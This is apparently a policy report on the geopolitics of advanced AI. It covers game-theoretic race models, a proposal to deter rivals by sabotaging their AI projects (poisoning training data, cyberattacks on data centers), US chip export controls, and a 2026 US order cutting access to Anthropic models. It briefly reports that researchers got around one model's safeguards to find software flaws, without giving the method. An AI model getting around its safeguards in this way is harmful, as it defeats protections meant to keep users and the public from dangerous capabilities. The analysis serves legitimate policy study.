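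Roussel and colleagues think governments are starting to see the cost as higher. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. But the people who would order a pause may not share these fears, and Trump has dismissed them. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though anyone can check the paper's formulas.

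### When a bigger catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, no catastrophe is bad enough to stop it. In his model, two states can both deploy a very powerful AI, and whoever does so first ends the race. If the AI is safe, the first state gets the prize. If it isn't, both suffer equally. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

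deploying first = chance of safety × prize − chance of catastrophe × its cost − cost of deploying

letting the rival deploy first = − chance of catastrophe × its cost

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment lowers the state's payoff by 10, and there is a 60 percent chance that the AI is safe.

| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
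|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | -70 | -120 | 0 |
| 1,000 | -350 | -400 | 0 |

Deploying first is better by 50 in both rows, though both states would prefer that nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. If the catastrophe's harm is 300, the region covers prizes between about 17 and 217. If the harm is 1,000, it extends to about 683, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which states act against their own interests.

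This follows from the assumption that a state can't bring about the outcome in the last column. If it waits, its rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous AI, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. If there were instead a 50 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, the expected loss in the first row would be 60 from waiting and 70 from deploying. In the second row it would be 200 from waiting and 350 from deploying, so the larger catastrophe would be the stronger deterrent. Even if the rival is 90 percent likely to deploy, waiting is better once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 1,250. The size of that loss is irrelevant to the choice only if the rival is certain to deploy.

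Tan makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has to wait. He also contrasts his result with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before a race begins and restraint can be stable. An agreement may therefore be possible only while each state still believes it can influence the other.

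Different beliefs about safety can give a state more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, it loses 150 in the first row by letting the rival go first, instead of 120. The reason to hurry gets stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. Sharing safety methods with a rival would reduce this pressure. *Triple Risk* mentions a precedent: during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

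Sharing the prize would also help, but the loser would need a large share. If a catastrophe costs 300, then under Tan's formula the loser would have to get 48 percent before each state would wait as long as someone who counted both states' losses would want. A state that had just won would have little reason to hand over nearly half the prize, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

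Threats might work better than promises, which are hard to believe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that each superpower should be ready to disable any AI project that might let its rival dominate it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists by default. They think a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective because armies want the abilities it would ban.

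The threatened sabotage would at first target the rival's AI project. Spies would learn what the rival was building, and insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, the attacker could openly launch cyberattacks on data centers and power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. A state can threaten small steps more believably than one enormous one, as with Schelling's aid donor.

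The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing even if sabotage often fails. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's original prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 3 from mutual restraint and 4 from racing alone. If sabotage would leave the racing state with nothing, a chance of success above 25 percent is enough to make restraint better. However, the other state has to be willing to carry out the attack. Suppose doing nothing would leave it with 0, successful sabotage would restore the 3, and a war would leave it with minus 20. Even if the sabotage was certain to work, it would be worth trying only if the chance of war was below about 13 percent. The racing state can therefore weaken the threat by convincing its rival that it would retaliate.

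Deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is building and knows that the other is prepared to sabotage its projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to spell out the steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. But they also favor secret sabotage, which conflicts with this. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so an attacker can hide its involvement. A victim that blames a software bug hasn't learned that racing leads to punishment, so secret sabotage can delay its current project without deterring the next one.

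A state also needs to know what it must do to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues would spare everyday AI services and target "destabilizing" projects. The closest they come to a specific line is the distinction between AI research that runs without people and research in which AI only assists. But a laboratory can move gradually from assisted to autonomous research, and *Triple Risk* notes that coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no final solution. A limit on the number of chips in one data center would be easier to check, but better algorithms would let a state do more with the same chips.

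Under the proposal, each side would also stay vulnerable to sabotage. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a similar understanding against fortifying data centers. They also advise American companies not to try to make their research safe from the best foreign spies, partly because rivals are more likely to be alarmed by a project they can't see into.

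### Hidden projects, scattered projects and escalation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could stop AI progress for long. Much of that progress comes from better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on any one site. As developers learn to train models across many smaller data centers, a rival will have to find more targets and will be less sure it has found them all. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the standoff is meant to gain time, not to last for decades. During that time, the threat of sabotage would give each state a reason to accept inspections.

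Better defenses could make the situation more dangerous. Hackers and spies might no longer be able to disable a project if AI systems fixed security flaws quickly and closer surveillance caught insiders. A rival would then have only missiles left. A state could also try to put its data centers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and that a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished or threaten something else. But such a threat would widen the conflict that the proposal is supposed to contain.

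The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. A state might wrongly conclude that a data center was training a superintelligence and bomb it. Or one government might think both sides understood the rules when the other had never taken them seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centers far from cities and improving cyberattacks so that states don't need missiles. These measures would limit the damage from an attack, but a government still wouldn't know how its rival would respond.

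Nuclear history offers some evidence on whether states would go that far. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not attack it. *Triple Risk* finds it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over ostensibly harmless activity, especially while many officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This reluctance makes preventive war less likely, but it also weakens the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. If officials were convinced that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, they might accept much greater risks, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

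### How a leading state could show restraint

A leading state can try to prevent an attack by convincing its rivals that it won't use its AI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this, comparing four kinds of signal that differ in when the state pays and whether keeping its word saves it money. Its examples of two kinds, sunk costs and installment costs, come from earlier research on how states show that they are willing to fight.

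| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would cost leaders their reputation |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its promise | Assets in escrow that it gets back if it shows restraint |

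Sunk costs and installment costs are both poor ways to show restraint, because a state that plans to dominate others has even more reason to avoid an early attack. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 20 to a restrained state and 60 to an aggressive one, which would later use its power. Both would accept a cost of 15 to look peaceful, but only the aggressive state would accept a cost of 30.

A reducible cost can show whether a state means what it says, because the state loses it only by misbehaving. If the aggressive state had to forfeit a deposit of 50 for dominating others, it would get 10 by dominating and 20 by holding back, so it would hold back. A public pledge works the same way, but the penalty for breaking it is probably much smaller. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a country that dominated the world would not need to care much about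 its reputation abroad.

Both signals are less convincing because the prize is so large. A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times over, and a state with a decisive advantage might take it back. Intentions can also change. A rival that trusts the current president does not know who will be in charge of a superintelligence in ten years.

The United States could instead try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it, whoever gives the order. Patell and Guest explain that this is very difficult because developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to confirm that nobody had altered the models or secretly built others. Even a well-behaved AI might invent something that the military could misuse. A more modest option would be for AI companies to write respect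 for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. This would signal restraint but not guarantee it, because a later government could change those documents.

Restraint has a better chance if the rival is uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 12.5 percent. If China would attack only above 10 percent, lowering the last estimate to 40 percent would be enough to prevent an attack. An imperfect signal could do that, and so could the ordinary diplomacy that Patell and Guest recommend alongside it. Boasts about global dominance could raise the danger above 10 percent again.

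### What inspections would change

Inspections make a pause less risky for a state that keeps to it. In this section's first example, a state had to think its rival was more than 50 percent likely to pause before pausing itself. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival 80 percent of the time, early enough for the state to start racing and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. That threshold would then fall to about 17 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification can be far from perfect and still work.

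Inspections can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if they are fast enough. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's original payoffs, a state that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices and 2 if its rival finds out and races too. Honest restraint gives it 3, so cheating has the lower expected payoff once the chance of early detection is above 50 percent.

It is less clear what the inspectors would look for. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Vaynman and Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian technology and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to control, because it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can detect. States could also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring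 built into chips. But companies also use the largest data centers to train and run commercial products, and satellite images can't show what the chips are computing. Katzke and Futerman concede that training spread over many sites would make inspection harder.

A more intrusive inspection could answer the question but might reveal military secrets or help a rival copy the technology. Coe and Vaynman see this tradeoff as the main reason arms control is rare. One remedy is to keep the data centers used for training separate from those that run military AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, though the two governments would still have to agree on who builds the inspector.

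The leader has more valuable secrets to lose than the laggard, and would also lose the chance to finish before anyone noticed. In return, it would be less likely to suffer a preventive attack. The laggard would have to give up any secret attempt to catch up, but it would learn how far behind it was and get early warning of a breakthrough.

Tan expects inspections to slow a race while both states are far from the finish, because neither has to fear a surprise. But if inspections show that the leader is about to succeed, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system while it still can. He therefore wants states to agree to share the benefits as well. An agreement to stop well before that point would also help, provided both sides could recognize when to stop.

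Inspections could also shift power within the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation, including rules on copyrighted material. If inspectors confirmed that China was not racing, that argument would be much weaker, and Congress and the public would have more bargaining power against the companies. The companies would gain bargaining power if inspectors found a secret Chinese project.

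A verified pause would probably help the laggard most, since it would no longer have to fear sudden domination by its rival. The leader would give up its chance at dominance in exchange for safety, which is worthwhile only if catastrophe or war is likely enough. Threats of sabotage would favor the state with better spies and hackers and fewer exposed data centers, and would put anyone living near a target at risk. In a Future of Life Institute poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but neither arrangement would give the public a direct say. The evidence for these claims is mostly theoretical. The models show which assumptions lead to a race, but nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, how officials in Beijing and Washington would weigh that risk against defeat, or whether a sabotaged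 state would retaliate.

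## US export controls on AI chips

A government can also slow a rival's AI projects without sabotage or a treaty, by blocking sales of the chips those projects run on. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. The US government can use these controls to hold Chinese developers back or as something to offer China in a negotiation, but it can't fully use them for both.

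### How control of a hub becomes power

Global networks for money, data and goods tend to have a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a state with legal authority over a hub can cut rivals off (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

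A state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. The United States and its allies had these for SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, so together they could watch transactions and shut countries out. On the internet, the United States could get information from American companies but had no institutions for cutting other states off.

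The United States has an agency that controls chip exports, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but many of the hubs in the supply chain are abroad. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. To cut China off, the United States therefore has to get a few foreign companies to cooperate.

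### Threats that combine many suppliers

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how a dominant state can get foreign companies to meet its demands without legal authority over them. In the model, a buyer can take delivery of goods and then refuse to pay. A supplier acting alone can only stop its own future sales. If the state gets many suppliers to stop together, the buyer has more to lose by cheating, so suppliers can trust it with larger orders. The state can then demand part of the extra value from these orders, as money, trade restrictions or political concessions. In an extension of the model, the state can also cut off companies that refuse its demands, which is closer to how export controls work.

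For example, suppose a foreign company earns 100 a year, including 30 from Chinese customers, and buys parts from several American suppliers. If one supplier cut it off, it could find a replacement and still earn 85. If all of them cut it off, it would earn 20. A single supplier's threat wouldn't make the company leave China, because it would rather lose 15 than 30. If all the suppliers made the threat together, the company would risk losing 80, so it would choose to give up its Chinese customers, even if its own government objected.

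Maggiori (2026) applies the model to ASML in a set of slides. The US government wants ASML to stop selling to Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC, and threatens to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. ASML weighs only its own lost sales, but the United States may gain far more than ASML loses, because ASML's machines could help China's whole chip industry. Companies are much more useful to pressure when this difference is large.

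### Why heavy use encourages substitutes

Countries that expect this kind of pressure can prepare for it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) adds an earlier stage in which they can build up their own industries. Suppose a country gets 100 if it can import from a dominant state and 40 if it can't. The dominant state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it can demand up to 60. By spending 10 on its own industry, the country could raise what it gets without the imports from 40 to 70.

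| What happens | Country keeps | Dominant state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays dependent | 40 | 60 |
| Country builds a substitute | 60 | 30 |
| Dominant state commits to demand only 35 | 65 | 35 |

Without a limit on demands, the country builds the substitute and the dominant state gets 30. If the dominant state could commit to demanding no more than 35, the country would do better by staying dependent, and the dominant state would get more. But once the country has given up its own industry, the dominant state will be tempted to demand 60. Clayton and colleagues think that dominant states value international rules partly because the rules make such limits believable.

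Even a small substitute can matter a lot. When a dominant state withholds everything it controls, the cost of the imports in question is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − share controlled)) ^ (1 ÷ (ease of substitution − 1))

Clayton and colleagues set the ease of substitution at 6 for most goods and services and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace.

| Share controlled | Cost multiplied by, most goods and services | Cost multiplied by, financial services |
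|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 367 |

If AI chips are as hard to replace as financial services, a rival supplier with a tenth of the market would greatly weaken the American threat, even though its market share alone might make it look unimportant.

### From the first controls to the remote-access rule

The first controls covered chips above certain performance levels and the equipment used to make them. The Biden administration tightened them in October 2023, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. Industry and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

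Selling fewer chips to China didn't prevent Chinese companies from using them in other countries. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that the controls relied on officials being able to tell who used a chip after its sale, notice when it passed through a third country and stop restricted companies from renting similar computing power. The controls gave officials none of these abilities. In November, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described one result: Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, was trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, which American law still allowed.

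A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls by using data centers in other countries. Bloomberg reported that the rule followed an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia (quoted in Political Wire, *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. A developer might therefore stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected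 operators, though training one large model that way would be harder.

Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The United States can't easily take back chips that an operator in Thailand already owns, but it can block further exports to it. An operator that needs new chips to stay in business will probably drop its Chinese customers, for the same reason the company in the earlier example leaves China.

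The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. This gives American cloud companies an advantage unrelated to China, because they can expand in Malaysia without waiting for a license, while Malaysian competitors have to apply for one.

### Nvidia, Beijing and Chinese developers

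Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has an obvious interest in criticizing them. In May 2025 he called them a failure and argued that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. His argument is nonetheless consistent with Clayton and colleagues' theory. The government also depends on companies like Nvidia to know their customers, although each company earns more by asking fewer questions.

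Chinese developers don't always want what their government wants. Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia chips, which helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. But the AI developer Moonshot reportedly got around both the American export controls and the Chinese import controls to train a model on Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia design (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

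The remote-access rule, which is meant to hold China back, may therefore strengthen Huawei against its own customers. Suppose a deal between Huawei and a developer is worth 100, and neither earns anything while they negotiate. If the developer could get 60 by renting Nvidia chips abroad, Huawei would have to offer it at least that much. If the rule reduces that alternative to 20, the developer can no longer credibly threaten to rent abroad, because it would get 50 from Huawei with equal bargaining weights. Huawei's share then rises from 40 to 50.

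### Evidence that the controls slow China down

The difference in computing power between the United States and China is large. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so it doesn't give the ratio between the countries. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

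Moonshot also acted as if losing access to foreign chips would hurt it. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company abandoned a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia the same week the United States announced the rule. Moonshot expects that losing all foreign chips would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The full effect isn't visible yet because operators that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a license.

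### Evidence that China is finding ways around them

Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training.

Some banned chips reach China despite the controls. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. With the usual eight chips per server, this would be 256 chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a developer would need many such deals.

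Another way around the controls is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This spares the imitator much of the costly work that went into the stronger model. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said the company kept changing how it accessed American models to avoid detection. He also said it had bought servers with banned Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand.

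In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

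Moonshot's plans suggest that distillation can't replace chips. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for its much larger next model. Distillation also works only while American companies sell access to their best models, and an imitator can't copy a stronger model until it becomes available.

### China's counter-threat: critical minerals

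China also controls hubs in the AI supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each step in the chain is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step in the supply chain | Index | Who dominates |
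|---|---|---|
| Printing the most advanced chips | 10,000 | One company, ASML |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 | China |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 | China |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | China |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | One company |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Three companies |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | Nobody |
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | Nobody |

These minerals are a small part of the cost of a finished product, so a higher price would matter far less than losing the supply altogether. If a chip that sells for thousands of dollars contains $2 worth of gallium, its maker can easily pay ten times as much for the gallium, but it can't make the chip without any.

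China's position may not last as long as ASML's. China dominates mineral refining more than the deposits themselves, and gallium is a byproduct of aluminum ores that many countries have. Other countries could pay to build refineries, while new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Each time China cuts off minerals, it gives other governments more reason to pay for a substitute, which is the same problem the United States has with its chip controls.

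The US and Chinese governments can each do serious damage to the other, as in a game of chicken. This helps explain why they have negotiated over chips and minerals together. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, China began to require licenses for exports of several rare earths. That July, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets.

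### Denying chips or trading them

A government that wants to deny China a capability should keep the controls whatever China offers, but one that wants concessions has to be willing to lift them. Suppose access to American chips is worth 60 to China, and providing it would reduce US security by an amount worth 40. A deal would create a total gain of 20. With equal bargaining weights, China would give up something worth 50 in return, and each side would be 10 better off. If the security loss were 80 instead, China wouldn't offer enough to make up for it, so the United States should keep the controls for the security they bring and not expect concessions.

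A control that will never be lifted gives the United States no leverage in a negotiation. Suppose a concession would leave China worse off by 20, and the end of the controls would leave it better off by 60. China should make the concession only if it sees more than a one in three chance that the United States will respond by lifting them. If there is no chance, China would just lose 20. Myerson's point about deterrence applies here, because China also has to believe the promise to lift the controls.

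The United States can't easily make that promise. In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, as The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. If Congress wrote the controls into law, the denial would be more believable, because China would have less reason to hope that pressure on the president could end them. But the president would also have less to offer, which would make a trade less believable.

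Trading chip access for concessions also has drawbacks. If China learns that it can get chips by withholding minerals, it has a reason to withhold them again. In 2025 the United States used chips partly to regain access to minerals that had been available a few months earlier. Allies may also become less willing to help. ASML gives up Chinese customers for a security policy, and the Dutch government could reasonably object if Washington then relaxed its own controls in exchange for something only Americans wanted.

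Renting out chips would suit a deal better than selling them, because a buyer keeps its chips even if it breaks the deal, while a data center can end a customer's access within minutes. This lets both sides proceed in small steps, like the alternating payments in Schelling's charity example. Data centers also keep billing records that show how much computing each customer uses. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training in such data with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguised their work. When the United States drives Chinese developers out of foreign data centers, it uses the chokepoint effect but gives up some of the panopticon effect. It could still license some rentals and attach conditions to them.

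Belfield proposes a more lasting bargain, in which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. This would reward safety measures that both superpowers might want, including some of the inspections that a mutual pause would need. However, it would work only while countries that refused to join could not buy chips elsewhere.

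### How governments could lose their hold over compute

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that time is running out for controls of this kind. He is mainly concerned with whether governments could restrain dangerous AI anywhere, including at home. At present they could, because most AI chips are in a small number of large data centers and a few factories make nearly all the new ones. That becomes harder as chips spread, new suppliers appear and developers learn to train one model across many small sites.

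Better algorithms may be the biggest problem for the controls. Estimates suggest that they cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 H100 chips to train today, a developer could train an equally capable one with fewer than 750, the approximate threshold in the remote-access rule, after about two years and four months of progress at the slow rate or eight months at the fast rate. Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse, because researchers would still know the methods.

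Better algorithms help developers with many chips as well as those with few, so the United States could stay ahead of China for a long time even as export controls lose the ability to keep any particular capability from spreading. That lead might be enough for commercial or military competition, but it wouldn't be enough if the concern is a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

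As US export controls lose leverage, China has a reason to stall and the United States has a reason to settle early. For example, the controls might secure a concession worth 50 this year but only 20 in five years. An early deal would need to include something that lasts, such as inspections, because China will have less to fear from breaking it later.

Barnett recommends that governments track chips while they are still easy to find, because following new chips out of a few factories is easier than searching for those already sold. Smuggling makes tracking harder because it leaves no formal records. A chip that Moonshot rents in Thailand is recorded in an operator's accounts, but one it buys on the black market may not be recorded anywhere. Strict controls could therefore deny China some chips now but, by encouraging smuggling, leave governments less able to locate others later.

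Chips could also contain hardware that limits their use. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works and that only an authorized party can renew. This would make a sold chip more like a rented one, because the seller could still withhold renewals after the sale. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. Development would take 18 months to 4 years, and getting enough of the chips into use would take another 4 years. By then many buyers might have another supplier, and they would have a good reason to prefer chips that the US government couldn't switch off.

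Clayton and colleagues' theory suggests that using the controls less often might slow the search for substitutes, but China has already had four years of restrictions and would probably keep investing in Huawei even if the US promised restraint. So far the controls have strengthened the US government against Chinese developers, and the latest rule favors American cloud companies over competitors in Southeast Asia and Brazil. Huawei has gained customers who have fewer alternatives, while Moonshot, Nvidia and foreign data centers with Chinese customers are worse off. There is fairly strong evidence that the controls make advanced chips scarcer in China. It is much harder to say how far they have delayed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have grown without them.

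## US control over allies' access to the strongest models

The strongest American AI models run in data centers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners, so foreign users can lose access to them as quickly as they can to rented chips. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners, from allied and rival countries alike, from using its two best models. Allied governments now have to choose between trusting the United States not to issue another such order and paying for a backup.

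### What the directive ordered

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and fix security flaws in software. About 200 institutions in 15 countries already had access to an earlier version, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

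On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

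The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) pointed out that the order made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan or the United Kingdom. Officials had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
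| June 26 | Still off | Commerce allows access for "certain trusted partners" |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Back worldwide | Back for a set of US organizations only |

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it blocks more harmless requests too. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Although Anthropic no longer needed a license, it was still consulting officials about which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

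### Why Anthropic settled

Anthropic had a plausible legal case. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had previously said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't clearly have that power already.

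But a company that is losing sales every day can't easily wait for a court to rule. Suppose each day offline costs a developer 3 and a judge needs 60 days to rule. Even if the developer is certain to win, suing will cost it 180, so on the first day it should accept any terms that cost less. A judge might suspend the order sooner, but the developer can't count on it. The government can therefore get concessions by threatening an order that a court might strike down.

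The government was also under some pressure because Americans had lost the models too. That pressure may be weaker next time. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can tell foreigners from Americans, a future order can cut off allies while Americans keep their access. This makes a threat to cut off allies more believable, although Anthropic probably made the change only to comply with the first order.

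Allied governments had no part in these talks. Anthropic's interests partly matched theirs because it wanted its foreign customers back, but none of its published commitments gives those customers notice of another cutoff. Other developers could see what had happened. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. President Trump had set up a review of new models earlier that month. It was officially voluntary, but a company that refused it now had reason to expect an export order.

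### What an ally loses

The June cutoff probably harmed allies less than the headlines suggested, because they could still use OpenAI's models and Anthropic's older ones. Some businesses had to stop mid-task, but many could switch to a slightly weaker model. A cutoff from all the leading American models would be much worse. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produced all 50 top-ranked models.

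The biggest gap would be in cybersecurity. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared the leading American models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 security flaws, the best American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

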